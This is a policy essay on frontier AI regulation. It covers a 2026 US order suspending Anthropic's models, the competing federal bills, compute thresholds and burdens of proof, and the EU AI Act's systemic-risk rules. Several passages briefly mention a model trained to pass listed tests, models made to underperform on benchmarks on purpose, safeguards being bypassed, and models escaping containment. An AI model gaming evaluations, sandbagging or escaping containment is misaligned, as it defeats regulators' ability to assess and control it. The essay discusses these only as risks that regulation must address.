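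For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about capture in AI policy. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, and nine mentioned their management of information. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. These are informed impressions that fall well short of Carpenter and Moss's test. Regulators with discretionary powers over frontier AI are so new that they have made few decisions to study.

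### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The best-documented use of discretion against an AI company in 2026 was an export control order that had little to do with industry capture. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from both models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so it disabled the models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of export controls of this kind.

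Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the order's legal basis. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, although the order covered foreigners from every country. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

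The essay argues that this was probably not enough. Export law covers the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory effectively takes the technology if it trains its own model on enough of those answers. But the essay points out that the same rules do not treat sharing the machine-readable version of a program as a release, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

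Commerce gave no details of its concern in the letter. According to Chow (2026) in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

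Anthropic complied but disputed the reasoning. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it said the only evidence it had received was verbal and narrow: someone could ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It had found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and it argued that applying this standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an interest in describing the evidence as weak, and the government did not publish its own account, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

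Commerce lifted the order on 30 June. According to Stanciuc (2026), *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic promised in exchange to look for and address security risks, help write standards for later models, and report any malicious activity it found to the government. The company Legion Legaltech had sued a week earlier, arguing among other things that a legal protection for informational materials covered the models.

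It is unclear whether the Commerce order was politically motivated. Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had flagged Anthropic as a supply-chain risk before the order. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power* reports that a federal judge found a government action against an AI company, apparently that designation, to be likely First Amendment retaliation, meaning unlawful punishment for the company's speech. But that ruling concerned a different decision, and a sincere security worry would also explain the sudden order. An official acting in good faith could have sent the same letter as one retaliating against the company. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's wider complaint that no coherent legal framework governs when the government should use this power or by what standard.

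The way the order ended raises another concern. An official who can shut down a product has leverage, and a company losing money every day may accept conditions that no law requires. The conditions in this case look fairly sensible, but a future official could demand improper ones, and the company might agree before a court heard the case or before there was an order to challenge.

### Depending on the people who hold the information

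Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the June shutdown partly on the lack of a trusted, standard process for evaluating frontier models, which leaves the government with blunt tools when concerns arise. On this account, better information would also leave less room for abuse, because officials could cite findings that companies could then contest.

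The EU's AI Office has the legal powers to check what companies submit, but few staff to do it. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, with fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. The unit can hire outside experts, but at that size it has to trust much of what several large companies submit.

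In the US, outside evaluators have begun working inside AI companies. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff had employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

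These terms do much to solve the information problem, but they may make capture more likely. Bank regulators have long worried that examiners who spend years inside one bank come to share its views, and some rotate their staff for that reason. A more basic difference from banking is that an AI company that admits evaluators voluntarily can decline to renew the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot turn its examiners away. Evaluators who want to keep their access therefore have a reason to be tactful, even if nobody asks them to be.

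### How two federal proposals would limit discretion

Two proposals from 2026 would replace these improvised arrangements with a statute. Both would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. They differ on who should decide whether a model poses that risk.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license evaluators. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its tests and methods for approval. The largest developers would each have to hire a licensed evaluator and give it unredacted records on request. The evaluator would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

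The bill also gives evaluators a reason to be strict. The Under Secretary must revoke an evaluator's licence if models it verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. An evaluator that keeps quiet to please its client therefore risks its business. But the bill shields evaluators from nearly all lawsuits by victims of a catastrophe, so their main risk is losing the licence. The developer also still chooses which licensed evaluator to hire.

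The emergency power belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend a model's development, release or internal use, first by a provisional order and then by a final one. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent, and the Secretary can skip advance notice if there is no time for it. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, which Commerce itself conducts, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding on current facts each time.

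Until there is a final order, courts can review a provisional order only on a claim that the emergency section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A company's claim that a particular order punished its speech might not fit that exception, though a judge could well read the exception broadly. A federal court in Washington can overturn a final order if it is "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful. This test mostly concerns whether the Secretary considered the evidence and reasoned sensibly from it.

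The June shutdown lasted 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could have imposed the same shutdown and withdrawn it after the same 18 days without a court ruling on whether the risk was real. It would have had to state a preliminary basis, send Congress a copy within three days and, if Anthropic asked for a hearing, hand over the information it relied on. It also could not have issued a second provisional order on the same facts. These are improvements on a confidential letter, but most of them depend on Congress or the press to act on the information disclosed.

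The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the emergency section the only means by which any federal actor may restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's text applies this limit even to the President. But an official who cited a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign military intelligence, could argue that the limit did not apply.

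Under Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, a judge would have to rule before a model could be blocked. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, says Commerce would have to petition a federal court and make the case itself, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Evaluators would register with Commerce but certify themselves, and a developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, the same deadline as in the House bill.

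| | June 2026 order | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides to block a model** | Commerce, by confidential letter | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| **The model during a dispute** | Off | Off | On, until the judge orders otherwise |
| **How a court treats the government's view** | Untested when Commerce lifted the order | Overturns it only if arbitrary or unlawful | Gives it no deference |
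| **Who vets the evaluators** | Nobody | Commerce licenses them | They certify themselves |

Critics objected to both halves of the draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that, without licensing requirements, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Nathan Calvin objected that the court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. Hashim also found the draft too rigid, because Commerce could never set standards for evaluators and only Congress could strengthen the rules. But he thought its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment were better than those in the House bill.

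Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes at length a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with workplace dangers. He promised to revise the wording on state laws, partly to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators. He also wrote that the blocking procedure would not replace export controls. If so, the draft might not have prevented the June order, although preventing such an order was presumably one of Anthropic's aims.

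Mowshowitz replied that frontier AI could cause irreversible harm, so the government should be able to take a model down before arguing its case, and the decision should then be open to a quick challenge in court. He accepted that officials might abuse this power, especially by threatening to use it.

Whether to suspend a model before a court rules depends on the size of the feared harm. Suppose the court needs 20 days to decide and a suspension costs the developer and its users $10 million a day, or $200 million in all. If the feared harm is $1 billion, the minimum in both proposals, suspending first is worthwhile only if there is more than a 20% chance that the model will cause it during those 20 days. If the feared harm is $100 billion, a 0.2% chance is enough. Cimino's caution is therefore reasonable for harms near the minimum, but Mowshowitz is right about the disasters that worry people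 most. A statute could accommodate both views by allowing a suspension of perhaps a week that lapses unless a judge extends it.

The choice of how to vet evaluators involves a similar trade-off. Licensing makes it harder for developers to shop for a lenient evaluator, but it also gives the government power over evaluators. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, so the same politician could issue an emergency order and influence whether the evaluator that had called the model safe kept its licence. Self-certification removes that power but leaves evaluators dependent on their clients. The House bill asks Congress's auditors to report every year on how independent evaluators are from the industry, but not on how independent they are from the Secretary.

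### Do bright lines escape capture?

A numeric trigger leaves the official who applies it little to bend, but interested parties can influence the number before it becomes law. In the early 1930s, American states set different weight limits for trucks, which officers at weighing stations had no discretion to change. Stigler found that the limits tended to be more generous where farmers used many trucks, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from competition by road.

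AI companies can do the same, and they supply much of the expertise that legislators rely on. In *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, Neely (2026) observed that proposals by a regulated party "tend to set the bar where the proposer can clear it". Cimino answered that the harm threshold came directly from California law. That fairly answers the charge that Anthropic invented the number for its own benefit, but companies had also lobbied over California's law. Influence can also continue after enactment if officials may adjust the number. The House bill would let the Under Secretary raise its compute threshold but never lower it.

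Drafting is at least easier to watch than a series of individual decisions. Within days of Anthropic's draft becoming public, critics found its weak points and got a promise of changes, although they saw it only because someone leaked it. But if a company wins the argument over a number, that number applies to every later case until the legislature revisits it.

Numerical thresholds protect much better against political targeting than against industry influence. An official cannot move a statutory line for one disfavoured company. If Commerce's only power in June had been a rule covering every model above a compute threshold, it could not have shut down Fable 5 and left comparable rivals running. It also could not have stopped Fable 5 alone if that had been the only dangerous model.

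## What can a combination do that a number or a judgment alone cannot?

Many proposals for AI law try to get the benefits of both approaches by using a number or a list to decide some questions and judgment to decide the rest. They do this in five main ways.

| Combination | What the law fixes in advance | What it leaves to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter, then assessment** | A compute line selects the models to examine | Assessors decide which of them need safeguards |
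| **Rebuttable presumption** | The law covers every model past the line | A developer can prove that its model should be exempt |
| **Number with designation** | The law covers every model past the line | A regulator can add models below it |
| **Broad duty with a safe harbour** | A list of steps counts as compliance | Someone must judge any other way of complying |
| **Standard that turns into rules** | Regulators add detailed rules as they learn | Broad principles apply until then |

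Filters, presumptions and designation settle which models the law covers. Safe harbours and gradual rule-making settle what a covered developer has to do.

With a filter or a presumption, the full duties apply to a model only if it is above the line and nobody has cleared it. This spares harmless models above the line but can't bring in dangerous ones below it. Designation can bring in models below the line but does nothing for harmless ones above it. Both powers are open to abuse, since the industry can lobby for exemptions and a government can use designation to go after a company it dislikes.

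Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute as a filter and capability thresholds as the main trigger for safeguards. Transformer suggests placing the line just above the current generation of models and raising it if tests find nothing dangerous.

A law can also set several thresholds, which makes each one less abrupt. Bommasani and colleagues point out that most risks vary continuously, while a single threshold divides developers into two groups. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes a 2024 American proposal with two tiers. Developers of lower-compute models would register them and run benchmarks, while developers of higher-compute models would need to submit a safety plan and get a permit.

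### An example with 200 invented models

Suppose developers release 200 models, 10 of them dangerous. (All the numbers are invented.) A compute threshold flags 40 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones. Assessors catch 90% of the dangerous models they examine and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones.

| Approach | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models wrongly covered | Assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
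| Line alone | 8 | 32 | 0 |
| Assessment of all 200 | 9 | 19 | 200 |
| Line, then assessment | 7.2 | 3.2 | 40 |
| Line, then assessment, plus one designation | 8.1 | 3.2 | 41 |

Having assessors review only the models above the line removes nine-tenths of the line's false alarms, with a fifth of the work of assessing every model. But the combination catches fewer dangerous models than the line does alone. The line flags 80% of them and the assessors catch 90% of those, so the combination catches 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Better assessors could raise this to at most 80%, because they would never see the two dangerous models below the line.

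Something else has to find those two. In the last row, the regulator learns about one of them, perhaps from an employee or a surprising test score, and sends it for assessment, which catches another 0.9 dangerous models on average. This assumes the regulator picks the right model. If it had to send ten models for assessment to find the dangerous one, it would need 50 assessments and would wrongly cover about 4.1 harmless models.

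Legislators could lower the line instead. If a lower line flagged 80 models, including nine of the dangerous ones, the assessors would again catch 8.1, but they would do 80 assessments and wrongly cover 7.1 harmless models. The workload under a low line can also grow quickly. Only two models had passed 10^23 operations in 2017, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, but more than 200 had done so by the time the paper was written.

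*Multistage Adjudication* (Kaplow, 2013) offers a general theory of when courts and agencies should drop a case and when they should keep investigating. It argues that the first step should usually be the one that gives the most useful information for the effort it takes. This supports counting compute first, which takes little effort. In the example, 5% of all 200 models are dangerous, compared with 20% of the 40 flagged by the count.

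Kaplow also expects that the cases an early step wrongly drops will not usually be the strongest ones. This is less reassuring for AI, because a model with little training compute can still be very dangerous. When researchers used MegaSyn, a specialised drug-design model, to look for the most toxic molecules, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Different countries' filters may also miss the same models. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every regime it surveys uses training compute as its trigger, and that none imposes a duty based on the compute a model uses when answering. A model that became dangerous by working longer on each answer could therefore escape all of those triggers.

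Under Kaplow's test for decisions about future conduct, such as licences, the regulator should also assess the other 160 models if the expected gain from stopping harmful acts exceeds the cost of investigating plus the cost of stopping harmless acts by mistake. At $260,000 per assessment, the figure from the earlier cost example, examining them would cost $41.6 million. It would catch 1.8 more dangerous models and wrongly cover 15.8 more harmless ones. If needless safeguards cost $1 million per model, the total cost would be about $32 million for each extra dangerous model caught. That would be worth paying if each of those dangerous models had a 5% chance of doing $1 billion in damage and catching it prevented the harm.

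Saving money is therefore a weak reason for a filter when the feared harm is this large. A better reason is that there may not be enough good assessors. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when it gained its enforcement powers. If assessors had to cover all 200 models and therefore caught only 72% of the dangerous ones instead of 90%, they would catch 7.2, the same number as with the filter.

### Who has to prove what

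A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that the law draws from a fact unless the affected party proves otherwise. American negligence law has one that resembles a compute threshold. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) explains that some courts presume that a person who broke a safety ordinance was negligent and require that person to produce evidence of due care. Other courts treat the violation as negligence in itself. A driver with a good reason for speeding might escape liability in a court that only presumes negligence.

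"Burden of proof" can refer to who has to produce evidence or to how sure the decision-maker has to be, and Hay and Spier separate the two. A law could require a developer to produce evidence that its model is safe without specifying whether the regulator must be 51% or 95% sure.

In Hay and Spier's model, both sides know what the evidence shows. The side with the burden of proof produces the evidence only if it helps its case, and the other side stays silent either way. So if a developer has the burden of clearing its AI model and doesn't produce test results it already has, the regulator can infer that the results are bad.

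The model also gives a formula for keeping the cost of producing evidence as low as possible. The regulator should have the burden if:

chance the model is dangerous × regulator's cost of showing danger < chance it is harmless × developer's cost of showing safety

In the 200-model example, 20% of the models above the line are dangerous, so the regulator should bear the burden of proof there unless its evidence would cost more than four times as much as the developer's (0.8 ÷ 0.2). Below the line, only 2 of 160 models are dangerous, so the regulator should bear the burden unless its evidence would cost more than 79 times as much. A fourfold difference is plausible because a developer knows its own model best, but a 79-fold difference is much less plausible. The formula supports making developers prove safety above the line and making the regulator justify each designation below it.

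US courts reason similarly about disputes over unpaid income tax, where taxpayers generally have the burden of proof because they have better access to the financial evidence. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes reforms and proposals that would use presumptions to help people injured by AI systems, who often can't get the evidence to prove a claim.

Hay and Spier's formula leaves out the harm from wrong decisions, and their model assumes that the evidence would be conclusive. For AI it often isn't, as Anthropic found when it assessed Claude Opus 4 against its biological weapons threshold. A developer may then have no conclusive evidence to produce, so its failure to produce any is weak evidence about the model, and the burden of proof decides the outcome. Suppose the evidence is ambiguous for 10 of the 40 flagged models. All 10 stay covered if developers have to prove safety,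 but all 10 are exempt if the regulator has to prove danger.

Making the developer bear this doubt makes sense if missing a dangerous model would do far more harm than putting needless safeguards on a harmless one. It also gives developers a reason to invest in better tests. But if the law required near-certainty that no test could provide, the presumption would be almost impossible to rebut, and the line would work much like a fixed rule.

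A presumption also doesn't ensure that the regulator sees all the evidence. Hay and Spier assume that if one side tried to mislead the court with only part of the evidence, the other would supply the rest. A regulator can't do that without access to the developer's records, so a presumption needs to come with a duty to disclose unfavourable results. Even the compute figure that triggers the presumption usually comes from the developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the three jurisdictions it compares has set up an independent technical means of checking that figure.

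### Safe harbours

A safe harbour makes an open-ended duty more predictable. For example, a law might require reasonable care and treat a developer as having taken it if the developer ran certain tests and hired an outside evaluator. A small company could simply take those steps, while a company with a better idea could use its own approach, though it might then have to persuade a regulator or court that the approach was good enough.

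EU law often uses technical standards to create a presumption. As Schuett and colleagues explain, if a company follows a standard written by an officially appointed body, the law presumes that it has complied with the underlying legislation (a "presumption of conformity"). This presumption helps the company, whereas one based on compute works against the developer.

Companies may do only what is on the list, or satisfy it without serving its purpose. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which diesel cars used software that reduced pollution during official tests but not on the road. An AI developer could similarly train a model to do well on the listed tests.

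One partial remedy is to make the safe harbour rebuttable. A regulator could then act against a developer that followed the list while knowing its model was still dangerous. The regulator would have to prove what the developer knew, so a developer that followed the list in good faith would keep most of its protection.

### From principles to rules

In 2024 Schuett and colleagues argued that for most safety practices nobody yet knew enough to write specific rules. They recommended starting with broad principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level, and having regulators and outside evaluators closely watch how developers applied them. A developer might have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. As good practices emerged and regulators gained expertise, the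 requirements would become more like rules.

Some requirements would become specific sooner than others. Schuett and colleagues thought that a law could already specify the kinds of information developers must report about their models. They wanted requirements on removing dangerous training data to stay general for now, even in voluntary standards, because nobody understood all the risks a data set could create.

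In their proposal, they assume that the risks are poorly understood and that safety practices are immature. They also assume that developers are best placed to improve those practices but lack the right incentives, and that the leading developers can cope with legal uncertainty. They accept that a law with more rules might be better if some of these assumptions are wrong.

The most important assumption seems to be that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. METR's work gives this some support, since METR could tell that Anthropic's risk report was inadequate without first writing a rule for what every such report must contain. But METR had experienced evaluators and access to an internal version of the report. A regulator with neither would struggle to judge the company's practices, and would probably write bad rules too.

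American nuclear regulation went in the opposite direction, starting with specific requirements for power plants and moving toward broader principles from the 1990s. By then the rules had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island, and critics considered them too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that, unlike in AI, the early regulators knew more than the industry did, because the US military had developed nuclear technology first. Starting with rules makes sense when the regulator knows enough to write them.

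Anthropic's early move away from fixed testing rules suggests that good rules for assessing dangerous capabilities may take longer to develop than hoped. The regulator also might never get the staff to write them. A legislature that chose this approach could set a date by which the regulator must publish its first detailed rules or explain why it is not ready.

### Do combinations cost twice as much?

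A combination can have the disadvantages of both its parts. The legislature has to choose a number, and someone still has to pay for assessments. A developer can keep its model below the threshold, or cross it and lobby the officials who grant exemptions.

This objection is right about administrative costs when there are few models. In the earlier cost example, a rule cost more to write than a standard but much less to apply. Suppose regulators write both, apply the rule to every model and send a fifth of the models to assessors. With 20 models, this combination costs about $8.2 million, compared with $6.2 million for either the rule or the standard alone. With 200 models, it costs $19.4 million, compared with $53 million for assessing them all. The combination becomes cheaper than full assessment at about 31 models.

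The value of a filter depends on how many models someone would otherwise have to assess, and there are far more of these than there are frontier models. A filter can also be cruder than a rule that decides a model's final treatment, so it may be easier to write.

Splitting an inquiry into stages can also create extra work. Kaplow gives the example of an investigation that costs 10 units if done all at once, but 6 units per stage if split in two. Stopping after the first stage saves only 4 units, and completing both costs 2 more than a single investigation. The extra cost arises when, for instance, lawyers have to question the same witness twice. This duplication is a small problem for a compute filter because assessors don't have to repeat the count.

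A more fundamental objection is that fixed steps can lead to worse decisions. In *Balancing Versus Structured Decision Procedures*, Kaplow examines areas of American law, including antitrust and employment discrimination, in which the plaintiff must show harm before the defendant has to show a benefit, and the court weighs the two only after that. Kaplow concludes that courts would make better decisions, and get better guidance on what evidence to collect, if they could weigh everything from the start.

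A compute filter has a similar weakness, since a model just below the line gets no further attention even if its test results are alarming. But Kaplow is writing about disputes already before a court, whereas an AI regulator first has to decide which of many models to examine. He accepts in *Multistage Adjudication* that it is often right to stop early, just as doctors don't give every patient every test. His criticism applies more strongly after the filter. If the law made officials assess a model's compute, then its capabilities, then its safeguards, and stop at the first favourable answer, they could clear a dangerous model. It would be better to let them consider all the evidence together.

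## How does the EU AI Act combine a number with a regulator's judgment?

The EU AI Act uses both a rebuttable presumption and designation to decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. Providers of these models (the companies that put them on the EU market) have the Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models. They must evaluate the models, assess and mitigate their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Most such models qualify by exceeding a compute threshold, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can exempt a model above the threshold or add one below it.

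### A moving definition and a fixed number

The EU AI Act uses a training-compute threshold as a proxy for a standard based on capabilities. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

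The definition is relative, so what counts as high-impact changes as the best models improve. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that it does not refer to "a fixed level of capabilities". (The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.) The number, by contrast, stays at 10^25 until somebody changes it, so it still covers old models such as the original GPT-4.

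*Recital 111* in the preamble to the EU AI Act describes training compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" (European Commission). It treats 10^25 floating-point operations as an initial threshold, to be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks.

The Commission's rule of thumb is that a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. But a model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify, even if its training used 10^24 operations, and a versatile model trained with fewer than 10^23 can qualify. Providers can assess for themselves whether a model is general-purpose. The 10^25 presumption is much firmer, because a provider has to persuade the Commission to set it aside.

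Read literally, Article 51 also covers a model below 10^25 if it is as capable as the best models, even without a decision by the Commission. This has little practical effect so far because, according to the guidelines, a provider currently has to notify the Commission only if its model passes the compute threshold or if it modifies an already covered model heavily enough. A very capable model below the threshold will therefore usually stay outside the regime unless the Commission designates it.

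### A model above the line

Suppose a company plans a model for public offices that work in the EU's smaller languages. It will have 120 billion parameters and train on 20 trillion tokens, so the main run will take about 6 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.44 × 10^25 operations.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model passes the threshold or it becomes known that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main run, so the two weeks will often start before training does. The company reports its compute to two significant digits, here 1.4 × 10^25, and explains how it got the figure. A company whose estimate is just under the threshold does not have to notify the Commission, but it must keep counting compute because later fine-tuning could take the model over.

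With its notification, the company can argue, and must provide evidence, that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. Its best argument is that the model will not match the most advanced ones. It could support this with forecast test scores and details of the model's design, data and training. The Commission will also consider how far the model is above the threshold. That helps the company here, since 1.44 × 10^25 is about a thirty-fifth of Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Grok 4, a 2025 model.

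The company cannot avoid its duties by pointing to its safeguards. If it promises to filter out questions about weapons, the Commission will treat the filter as one way of meeting those duties. In principle, a provider could also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that the model poses no systemic risk for some other reason, though the guidelines give no example of such an argument.

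The company's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, a test close to the one in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it first sends the company a draft decision, and the company can respond and see the Commission's file. If the Commission then rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, which on a strict count of operations is a little over two-thirds of the way through the training run. If it accepts them, the duties end when it notifies the company. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

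A company that sends arguments has to start complying with the duties while it waits for an answer, even if its case is strong. Article 52 sets no deadline for that answer.

### A model below the line

Another company releases a model that took 6 × 10^24 operations in all to train, so it does not have to notify the European Commission. The model is unremarkable at most tasks but matches the leading models at finding flaws in software, and 12,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it.

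The European Commission can designate the model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel, for which it recruited 60 independent experts. An alert needs votes from a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which would be 31 if all 60 seats are filled.

Article 90, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, lets the panel send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions in Article 51. Article 52 mentions only the first kind of alert as a route to designation. This probably makes little difference, since the second kind could still prompt the Commission to act on its own initiative. After either kind of alert, the Commission can demand information or evaluate the model.

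The Commission must judge the model against the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists in full.

| Criterion | Number or judgment? |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Number, with no cut-off |
| Quality or size of the training data | Size is a number with no cut-off; quality is a judgment |
| Training compute, or the estimated cost, time or energy use of training | Number, often an estimate, with no cut-off |
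| Types of input and output, such as text or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each | The types are facts; the state of the art is mostly a judgment |
| Tests of capability, including adaptability, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Judgment, partly based on scores |
| Reach in the EU market | The law presumes a high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU; below that, judgment |
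| Registered end-users | Number, with no cut-off |

Most of the criteria involve numbers, but only reach has a cut-off. The Annex doesn't weight any of the criteria, which leaves the list open to Diver's objection to unweighted factors. In this case, the model's compute and size count against designation, while its skill with software and its 12,000 business users count in favour, and the Commission has to decide how much each matters.

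It is also unclear whether reach alone would be enough to designate a model. Article 51 allows designation for "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the best models, which suggests that a mediocre but very popular model could qualify. But Article 3 defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and the model's provider could argue that this definition excludes it.

If the Commission designates the model, the duties begin when the company learns of the decision. After six months the company can ask for a reassessment, but it needs "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". It could probably argue that rivals had since overtaken it. To argue that officials had misread the original tests, it would have to go to the EU's courts instead.

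A company that hid a run above 10^25 would be worse off, because the Commission could designate its model for failure to notify, with duties backdated to when the model met the condition, and could fine the company.

Providers of designated models can later request a reassessment, which seems to be unavailable for presumed models. Article 52 lets a provider argue against the presumption only "with" its notification, and it limits reassessment to models that the Commission has designated under Annex XIII. The provider of an ageing presumed model could argue that it no longer matches the most advanced models and so no longer meets Article 51, but the Act gives no procedure for making that case.

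### Changing the number

Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the threshold and add benchmarks "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council of member states can block. The Commission has said it could change the value, add further thresholds, or both. Article 52 gives it a similar power over the criteria in Annex XIII.

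The Commission can revise its number much more easily than legislators can pass a new statute. Unlike the Under Secretary in the US House bill, it can lower the number as well as raise it.

In October 2025 the European Commission (2025) published technical advice in six studies by outside experts, produced for its science service, the Joint Research Centre. The studies recommend different things and do not represent the Commission's official position.

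In a study of the compute threshold, Heim and three co-authors recommended raising it from 10^25 to 10^26. They thought the lower number would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a threshold works best when it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced. They also wanted the Commission to review the number twice a year. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while limited staff and society's adaptation to AI are reasons to raise it, since a capability that is dangerous when new may matter less once people have built defences.

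Whether the number should rise or fall over time depends on what the law is for. The paper leaves that open, but the definition in Article 3 more or less settles it, because it compares each model with the best of its time. On that reading, the number should rise as the best models improve.

In a second study, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) proposed measuring capability directly by testing models on a set of existing benchmarks and combining the scores. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so principal component analysis, a statistical technique, can find a weighted total that captures most of the differences between models. A model would count as having high-impact capabilities if its total reached that of a chosen reference model.

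Suppose, in a simplified version, the weights are 0.3 for general knowledge, 0.3 for science, 0.2 for mathematics and 0.2 for coding. A reference model that scores 70, 50, 60 and 90, in that order, gets 21 + 15 + 12 + 18 = 66. A new model that scores 68, 62, 80 and 86 gets 20.4 + 18.6 + 16 + 17.2 = 72.2, so it qualifies, even though it scores slightly lower on knowledge and coding.

A model that did badly enough on one benchmark would not need to take the rest, which would save work. Hobbhahn and colleagues tried the method on more than 30 models with four benchmarks, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the reference. They recommended updating the tests, the threshold and the measurement procedure every six months.

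This fits the Act's definition better than compute does, and it would catch an efficient model that a count of operations misses. But the study leaves the choice of reference model to the regulator, as a matter of law, policy and risk. Keeping GPT-4o as the reference in late 2026 would cover a very large number of models, while switching to the current leader might cover only one. Companies could also make their models underperform on purpose, though most want high scores to advertise. And a basket of general tests would miss the software specialist in the example above, because its average results hide one dangerous skill.

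A third study proposed treating the number of people who use a model as a key indicator of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. A provider can count its registered users fairly easily, but only after release.

### What the Commission has done so far

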